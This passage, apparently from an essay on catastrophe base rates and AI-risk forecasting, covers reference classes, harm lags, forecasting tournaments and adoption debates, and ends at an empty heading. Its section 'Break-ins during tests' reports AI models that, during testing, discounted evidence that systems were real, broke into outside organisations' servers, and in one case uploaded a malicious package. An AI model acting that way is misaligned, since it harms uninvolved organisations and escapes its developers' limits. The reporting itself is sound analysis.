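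Steinhardt puts the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year. No event since 1500 has been that large, so this figure extends a pattern found in smaller ones. Among events that killed at least 1%, the frequency falls roughly in proportion to the size:

yearly rate of events killing at least a share *r* of humanity ≈ 0.02 × (1% / *r*)

An event ten times as deadly is therefore about a tenth as frequent. Only the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth passed 10%. Two such events in the roughly 2,250 years the list covers is a rate of about 0.1% a year, half of Steinhardt's figure. Either estimate could be right, since historians know much less about early disasters than recent ones.

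The count at 1% is also less reliable than it looks. A draft of the post, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, includes the underlying numbers. China's wars of unification in the third century BC are just above the threshold, with 2 million deaths in a world of 196 million people, and the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–61 is just below it, with 29 million deaths in a world of 2.97 billion. Nobody knows either death toll precisely enough to say which side of 1% it falls on. For the Second World War, the draft gives 70 million deaths in one table and 91 million in another.

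The rate may also have changed. The number of recorded catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that people recorded more of the later ones. There have been far fewer since about 1960, and none of the seventeen events on the list happened after the Second World War. But if the chance of such an event were still 2% a year, there would be about a one in five chance of an 81-year gap, so the recent calm is fairly weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

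Counting catastrophes by calendar year may be a mistake, because their frequency could depend on economic growth rather than time. The world economy doubled as many times between 1900 and today as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes depended on growth, recent decades should have had many more of them than earlier ones. Steinhardt doesn't see this in the data but leaves the question open. The answer matters to anyone who expects a century of technological progress in a decade, because that decade might also bring a century's worth of catastrophes.

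### Why technology barely appears in the count

Steinhardt concludes that technology did not directly cause most human catastrophes. By this count, none of the many things people have invented has killed 1% of humanity within a decade. The mere fact that a technology is new is therefore a poor reason to expect it to cause a catastrophe.

This is partly a result of the categories. Steinhardt left out technological disasters after finding that their death tolls were much smaller, so a death from a bomb counts as a death from war. It is hard to know how many of the war deaths were caused by technology. In the Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor points out that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Landau-Taylor guesses that new weapons such as tanks and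 aircraft caused less than a tenth of the Second World War's deaths, which supports Steinhardt. But even a twentieth of the war's 70 million deaths is 3.5 million, enough to put the new weapons among the 85 events on their own.

Smoking, the deadliest slow harm in this dispute, is a clearer omission from the count. The historian Robert Proctor estimates that it killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. If so, the toll was nearly 6% of the people alive in 1907, compared with 3.1% for the Second World War by the same measure. The list of 85 has no time limit, so smoking ought to be on it, but none of the five Wikipedia lists covers it.

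The list of seventeen cannot show whether calamities are usually fast, because it excludes any that lasted ten years or more. The working tables in Steinhardt's draft contain nine more events that killed at least 1% over a longer period, including the Mongol conquests and the European colonisation of the Americas. With those added, about a third of the events were slow. The tables record how long each event lasted, but not how much time passed between the introduction of a technology and the start of the event. Measuring that lag would require a technology with a starting date.

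Sources disagree even about how long past catastrophes lasted. Steinhardt dates the Black Death to 1346–53 and estimates that it killed 27% of humanity, so it would easily meet the forecasting tournament's threshold of killing 10% of humanity within five years. Scott Alexander thought it might not, because he used a smaller death toll spread over a few decades.

Steinhardt uses the count mainly to look for features that past catastrophes shared. Most involved a very large natural event, an organism that copies itself, or a coordinated group of people seeking land or power. Engineered viruses copy themselves. Steinhardt thinks AI programs can too, and that they could also form power-seeking groups, since they might learn to coordinate better than people do. From the count, Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and then adds 10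 percentage points for AI. Two-thirds of the 15% total therefore comes from a judgment about one technology rather than from the historical count.

### One technology in five reference classes

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to choose a reference class, the group of things that AI is an example of. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, uses many reference classes to estimate how likely it is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) with abilities beyond those of humans would cause human extinction. The chance by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class and how he combined the estimates.

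The table gives his weighted average for each class over fifty years.

| Reference class | What he measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Estimated chance that each kills everyone | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
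| Past inventions that looked threatening | Extinctions so far, which is none | 3.9% |
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Every event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and no one can tell from the frequencies alone which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More data on asteroids would improve the first row of the table, but it would not make asteroids a better comparison for AI.

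The last row shows how much the base rate can depend on a definition, even within one class and with the same facts about the animals. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans reached their part of the world. If only humans count as a newly intelligent species, the base rate is 50%. Counting all eight species of great ape reduces it to about 6%, because Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has driven another species to extinction. Counting all 450 or so primates reduces it to 0.1%.

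The row for past inventions has a different weakness, which is that nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from an assumption that works like having already seen half an extinction and half a harmless invention. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

With seven past inventions this is about 6%, and with eighty-one it is about 0.6%. His own estimates span almost the same range, depending on whether he counts broad categories of invention or individual ones. Grouping all nuclear technologies together makes AI look more dangerous than listing them separately does, which is hard to defend. Freitas-Groff calculates that even the longer list's harmless record is compatible with a risk of about 5% from each threatening invention.

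Critics of such exercises call them "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low one. That seems right. Someone who puts the risk at 5% is probably relying on the comparison with humans and other animals, and can then defend it. Freitas-Groff describes his work as rough and full of judgment calls, and wants people to adjust the numbers afterwards.

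### Does mass harm take decades?

"Mass harm takes decades" is a rule of thumb about how long harm takes to begin, so it can be checked against the cases in the earlier sections. In the table, the first mass harm is the first event or year with roughly a thousand deaths or more. The table gives the time to that point from the technology's invention, and also from its arrival in the place concerned or its wide use.

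| Technology | Invention to first mass harm | Lag | Arrival or wide use to first mass harm | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Gunpowder, ninth century, to wars of the fifteenth to nineteenth centuries | 600–1,000 years | First Māori battle with muskets, 1807 or 1808, to Hongi Hika's campaign of 1821 | About 14 years |
| Aircraft | First powered flight, 1903, to Barcelona, 1938 | 35 years | German air units in Spain, July 1936, to Barcelona, March 1938 | 20 months |
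| Nuclear weapons | Fission, 1938, to Hiroshima, 1945 | 7 years | First test, July 1945, to Hiroshima, August 1945 | 3 weeks |
| Radio | Wireless telegraphy, about 1895, to Rwanda, 1994 | 99 years | RTLM's first broadcast, July 1993, to April 1994 | 9 months |
| Cigarettes | Rolling machines, about 1880, to lung cancer deaths, about 1935 | 55 years | Spread during the First World War, about 1915, to about 1935 | 20 years |
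| **Median** | | **55 years** | | **20 months** |

The dates for firearms and cigarettes are approximate, and the radio row counts only the deaths that RTLM may have added. With those caveats, the rule describes the lag from invention fairly well. It also holds if radio is dated from the start of regular broadcasting in 1920, which leaves the median at 55 years, or if radio is dropped, which reduces the median to 45.

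The median lag from arrival is much less stable. Armies used aircraft widely from 1914, and counting from then instead of from their use in Spain raises the median from 20 months to 14 years. Counting muskets from the large shipment of July 1821 lowers it to 9 months. Requiring ten thousand deaths replaces Barcelona with Hamburg and raises it to 7 years. All of these choices are reasonable, so the only safe conclusion is that the lag from arrival is usually far shorter than the lag from invention, and in this table it never exceeds twenty years.

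A forecaster would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two columns. Which column applies depends on whether the technology is still in the laboratory or already in wide use.

### From the first passengers to the first disaster

A different rule concerns accidents. *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, a June 2025 essay by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, begins with two gaps between a technology's introduction and a deadly accident. The first public passenger locomotive entered service in September 1825, and the first railway disaster with mass casualties came in May 1842, when a train to Paris derailed and at least fifty people died in the fire. The first airplane passenger flew in May 1908, and eleven years later an airliner bound for Milan broke up, killing all twelve people on board. Goedecke dates the first publicly available language model to ChatGPT, in November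 2022, and says its first disaster is still to come.

Gaps of eleven and seventeen years would put the first such disaster between late 2033 and late 2039, but the essay does not forecast those dates.

The dates do not support it, because Goedecke uses a different threshold for each technology, fifty deaths for trains and twelve for aircraft. In 1815 an experimental steam locomotive exploded in County Durham, killing more than a dozen people, most of them spectators. Under the aircraft threshold, that explosion would count as the first railway disaster, ten years before the first public passenger service. The starting date for language models is doubtful too. OpenAI published an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019, and counting from then would shift the whole period more than three years earlier.

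Goedecke also leaves out deaths involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, industrial machines and military targeting. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) makes a similar comparison but includes them, and mentions Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber self-driving car killed in 2018. Its title refers to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Seven people died, too few to meet even the lower of Goedecke's thresholds, but the accident grounded the shuttles for over two years. The essay concerns a future event that shocks an industry into changing its habits, even if the event is not especially deadly.

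Accidents are probably better measured against use than against calendar years. Few people travelled by train in the 1820s, whereas ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days. If the chance of a disaster depends on how often people use something, language models should have had their first disaster much sooner than trains did. They had gone two and a half years without one when Goedecke wrote, which suggests that a single conversation is far safer than a single train journey. This is weaker evidence about the safety of AI agents, which take actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Goedecke thinks the first disaster will probably involve an agent, perhaps one that wrongly cuts off people's benefits or evicts them.

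Even a reliable rule about first accidents would not predict mass harm. Engineers learned about the strength of wings from the Milan crash, nineteen years before the raids on Barcelona, but they learned nothing from it about the danger of bombers.

### Cases that are missing from the table

Five cases are too few to narrow down the typical lag much. If they were a random sample, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all five fell on the same side of the true median. We could then say with about 94% confidence only that the median lag is between the shortest and the longest of the five, which is seven years to several centuries from invention, or three weeks to twenty years from arrival.

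The cases in the table are not a random sample, which is a more serious problem. New Zealand, Spain and Rwanda are included because people died there, so the table can help us estimate how quickly harm came but not how likely it was.

Some cases have not finished, such as the wait since Nagasaki for another nuclear attack. A table of lags can include only technologies that have already done mass harm, which makes recent technologies seem to cause harm sooner than they do. A technology invented in 1996 can be in the table today only if its lag was thirty years or less. If half of that year's inventions cause a calamity after ten years and the other half after sixty, a researcher today would find only the ones with ten-year lags.

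Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard method is to keep those patients in the data and record how long each has survived so far. Doing the same for technologies would require a full list of inventions that have not yet caused a calamity. Such a list is hard to draw up because most inventions never come into use, as the historian David Edgerton points out, and somebody has to decide which ones were ever capable of mass harm.

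### When the largest event outweighs the rest

In heavy-tailed data such as death tolls, a single observation can change the average substantially, which rarely happens with quantities such as human height. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event, as Clauset and Woodard (2012) note in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. Even good data on the hundreds of attacks before that day would have given a researcher a poor idea of how bad an attack could be.

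Among global catastrophes, too, a single event can make up much of the total. When the percentages for the seventeen events on Steinhardt's list are added up, the Black Death, which a count beginning in 1500 would leave out, accounts for 40% of the sum.

Under Steinhardt's formula, if catastrophes become rarer in exact proportion to their size, the expected number of deaths is the same for every tenfold range of sizes. Events that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill an average of about 0.05% of the world's people a year, and so would events that kill between 10% and 100%. Half of the expected deaths across these two ranges would therefore come from events of a size that nobody has seen for more than six centuries. The formula may well fail for such large events, as it does for small ones, in which case there is no good estimate of the deaths to expect from them.

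Most new technologies have done little harm, and the median one will probably do little harm in future. But the median doesn't help us decide how much to spend on precautions if one invention in a hundred does more damage than the other ninety-nine combined.

### Extinction leaves no record

Any count of past human extinctions will be zero, however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to count one. The same effect can distort counts of disasters that nearly caused extinction. People are less likely to survive a history with many such disasters, so survivors will tend to find unusually few in their past. Philosophers call this an anthropic shadow. Freitas-Groff lists it among the reasons to doubt his own figures for extinction threats.

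Philosophers disagree about how far to take the anthropic shadow argument. If half of a hundred inhabited planets were perfectly safe and the other half had an even chance of extinction each century, about seventy-five would still have people after one century. All seventy-five would have a record without extinction, but fifty of them would be the safe planets, so a survivor who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely would have some reason to think their own planet is safer than they first assumed. Those who take the argument most seriously object that people could never have found themselves on a dead planet, so being alive should not change their estimate of the risk.

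The effect is small for most of the harms in this dispute. Bombing, smoking and radio propaganda left nearly everyone alive to record the deaths. Even a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so it is reasonable to treat the years since 1945 as ordinary evidence. The argument applies mainly to the claim that AI will not cause extinction because nothing has so far.

### Why count at all?

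Despite these objections, base rates are still useful, because people who ignore them and study the new technology directly tend to tell stories. Steinhardt argues that most stories about the future are too specific to be probable and rely on short, simple chains of causes, whereas real catastrophes usually have several causes. For example, famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. A base rate gives the forecaster a starting number that does not depend on how vivid the story is.

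Predictions of technological apocalypse are a good reason for this caution, and Landau-Taylor describes a long series of them. In a British parliamentary debate in 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs, whose fallout might stay lethal for years, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would end all life. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of materials or poison the planet.

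None of these disasters happened when predicted, and Landau-Taylor thinks the failed predictions followed the same pattern. Careful thinkers showed that a disaster was possible in principle, others then argued much more loosely that it was close, and the public lost interest after twenty or thirty years.

This is useful evidence, mainly against confident claims that the end is near. It is weaker as a base rate because the predictions failed in different ways. Some of the warnings probably helped to prevent what they described. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving the pollution problem, but notes that most rich countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. The claims about nuclear war are untested, since there has been no such war. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation but right that bombers would destroy cities, so a count that includes only apocalypses would class his warning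 as a false alarm even though the war killed 70 million people.

The selection is also one-sided, since there are plenty of failed reassurances as well as failed prophecies of doom. The previous section described products that experts had declared safe, including leaded petrol, and a study that judged only four of 88 alleged false alarms to have been false. Landau-Taylor accepts that weapons have become more destructive since 1918 and that the record does not show whether an apocalypse is five years away or five hundred. He recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits, which requires more than a base rate.

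### Forecasts that had 25 years to come true

Hardly anyone has tested whether experts' long-range forecasts do better than a base rate. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often difficult to score. An exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997.

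The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four who specialised in nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997, including eleven specialists. The 1997 group also answered forty questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. They spent about a minute on each country.

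Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score,

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the probability the person gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They compared people with two simple methods. One always predicts that nothing will change. The other gives every country the true base rate for the period, such as 12% for becoming an openly nuclear state within 25 years. Nobody could have known that number in advance, so it is a demanding benchmark.

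| Question | Years ahead | No change | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear states | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear states | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear states | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

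In forecasts about nuclear weapons, the experts did no better than the simple methods over five years, when almost nothing happened. Over 25 years their error was half that of the base rate, because they picked out the right countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average chances of 71% to 75%, while non-experts gave them just over 50%. The experts gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan 5% or less. Their worst miss was Iran, which they gave 52%.

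Experts and non-experts both expected more proliferation than occurred, as Kennedy had in 1963, but the experts overestimated it less. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

Expertise did not improve forecasts of border changes. Tetlock and colleagues favour one commentator's explanation that building a bomb requires a few well-understood steps, whereas borders move for many different local reasons. But experts and non-experts both beat the base rate on borders too, so informed judgment still had some value.

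The study is small, and its design favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and concede that critics can attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear forecasts drew on half a century of work on bomb-making, and the experts already knew which governments had weapons programmes. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new technology. The results are a good reason to adjust a base rate when the causes are well understood, but a much weaker reason to trust experts when the causes are not.

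In 1997 the same people estimated the risk of a nuclear attack in war. The experts' average was 5% within ten years, 11% within 25 and 40% within a hundred, all of which correspond to a yearly risk of roughly 0.5%. The non-experts said 13%, 18% and 42%, which implies a yearly risk that starts above 1% and then falls by more than half. The experts were more consistent, and they also scored better because no attack had taken place by 2022.

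That second advantage depended on a single event, nuclear war, not happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the experts' error would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73. The experts would then have had the worst record on the most important question, despite having the best record on ordinary ones. Because history ran only once, we can't tell whether they judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

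## What each view predicts about artificial intelligence, and the evidence so far

People on both sides of the argument about AI have written down their probabilities and what would change their minds. The fullest record is the Forecasting Research Institute's study from April and May 2023, which included 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to check Karger's reading, mentioned earlier, that the groups disagreed largely about timing.

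### Eight weeks of discussion

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks both groups read each other's arguments, wrote forecasts and talked online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

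The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on even that small drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI.

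The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outthink humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. These dates don't measure harm, since some participants thought such a change might turn out well.

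The sceptics put the date so late because they assumed that complex change is slow. They expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and companies to take years to adopt what laboratories produced. The concerned participants thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to help. They started instead from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, although those extinctions are themselves a reference class.

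The groups also reasoned in opposite directions. Sceptics tended to list the steps that would have to happen for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If extinction requires four steps and each has a one-in-five chance, the risk is

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

If survival requires four safeguards to hold and each has a 95% chance of holding, the risk is

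1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

These are close to the two groups' medians, and none of the inputs is absurd. The result depends mostly on which outcome a person treats as the default.

### How much of the gap is about timing

The participants also forecast a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median forecast for three periods and the average chance per year, which is that median divided by the number of years in the period.

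| Period | Concerned | Per year | Sceptics | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.45% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.03% | 12% | 0.12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.001% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Whole period | 40% | | 30% | |

The figures for each period don't add up to the totals because each is a separate median. The concerned group put about nine-tenths of the risk before 2100 and expected little danger after that. The sceptics' estimate of the yearly risk is about the same before and after 2100.

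The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how complete a disaster would be as well as when it would come. The concerned group's final forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader outcomes, its forecast was less than 5 times as high by the same date and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Measured as ratios, most of the convergence came from including outcomes short of permanent ruin. In percentage points, however, the gap widened from 20 to 27 with the broader outcomes and shrank to 10 only over the longer period.

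Even the sceptics gave about a one in thirteen chance of something terrible this century, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent experts in general.

### Later forecasts and their accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

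In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

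The experts' forecasts fall between those of the two camps of 2023. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument about a compressed century. The AI models' higher forecasts deserve some attention because in July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But the four models' forecasts for 2050 varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody knows whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to events this rare.

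The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, the experts saw a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives very roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Many respondents expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

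The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 shorter-term questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

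More recent forecasts have been more accurate, though some were still too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts for 2025 with the results. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of hacking skill, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. That happened about a year later, when OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI in November, as Understanding AI reported.

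In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

These results count against anyone who is calm about AI because they expect it to improve slowly. They matter less to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion, which allows for AI methods improving at any speed.

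### Catastrophes that build up

AI could also cause a catastrophe that builds slowly and then happens quickly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

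The accumulative kind has a long onset lag and possibly a very short final stage. The forecasting tournament's definition would count only the final stage, and only if enough people died within five years. Accumulation would also be hard to correct, for much the same reason as asbestos. People might notice every fraud and every lost job without anyone measuring how much resilience was left.

Narayanan and Kapoor take many of these harms seriously, including the loss of trust, concentrated power and mass surveillance. Kasirzadeh's distinction matters to them because it links such harms to an outcome they treat as speculative. But the link is hard to test because nobody has said how much weakening a society could withstand, and societies have often survived several crises at once.

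The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, though the totals do not show how much of this involved AI. The panel's median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If AI progress is rapid, the experts also see about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

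### Normal or abnormal technology

More than a billion people now use AI, but most workplaces use it lightly. A quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

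Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this pattern, in which people try a chatbot quickly but firms take much longer to reorganise around it. They also cite a review of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals tried a newer tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it missed two-thirds of cases.

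*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, objects that these examples come from the most cautious institutions. The group thinks the boldest users will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking anyone. In another study, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

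Those figures seem to count any use at all, so the point about intensity still stands. They do weaken the claim that dangerous uses spread last, because doctors' decisions can kill people and no regulator slowed this adoption. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, and a mistake harms one patient at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system would have to prove itself in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as a counterexample. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to using it to check facts. The episode shows that a large firm will release something carelessly and that the public will forgive it, but it is much weaker evidence that the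 operator of a power grid would behave the same way.

The AI Futures Project thinks adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matters most for mass harm. The laboratories already know how to use AI and face little regulation, and the group expects AI to be improving itself there within two to ten years, between 2027 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automated research instead of a sudden break. The group replies that its own forecast is also gradual, but very fast.

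If AI did improve itself at that speed, low average use among businesses would offer little protection. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay excludes military AI, so the two sides have hardly debated militaries, one of the three groups of users.

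The two sides also disagree about whether AI will far exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because so much depends on chance that people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting is a good example but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level.

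The latest results don't yet favor either view. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. AI has almost caught up in about a year, which is equally consistent with AI reaching a limit near human ability and with AI soon surpassing it.

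*AI is Not Normal Technology* compares such predictions with chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later. A computer had beaten the world champion within thirty years of Levy's bet, so a sceptic's early success is weak evidence about the long run.

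### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models began entering real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face's servers during testing. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in August (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's models had also broken into real systems.

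Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four cases. The company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

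These incidents fit poorly with one part of the slow view, Narayanan and Kapoor's position that risks come mainly from deployment. The break-ins happened during development, before any customer was involved. Several companies had the same problem within a few months, which suggests that it was not one laboratory's mistake.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about mass harm. None of the companies reported deaths or damage on a large scale. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, people had switched off some of the safeguards. Breaking into a server is also far easier than keeping access while defenders try to remove the intruder. The slow view also predicts that small failures will come first and that developers will learn from them. The incidents fit that prediction so far, although it is too early to know whether the lessons will last.

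AI-assisted attacks by people are a separate danger. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about thirty companies and government agencies.

### The PHP flaws

A few weeks later, AI helped defenders. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

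Defenders had to act within days because the vulnerable software was shared infrastructure, already running on most of the web. This is one of the ways, also seen with poison gas, that harm can avoid the delay of slow diffusion. The case also shows that AI can speed up the repair, which many arguments for fast harm leave out.

But the defenders may have been lucky in who found the flaws first. An attacker who found them would have had no reason to tell anyone. An attack on websites also doesn't kill people directly. It could do enormous financial damage, and it could kill people indirectly if hospitals or utilities depended on the affected systems, but the PHP case was far from a test of that.

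### The warnings of September 2026

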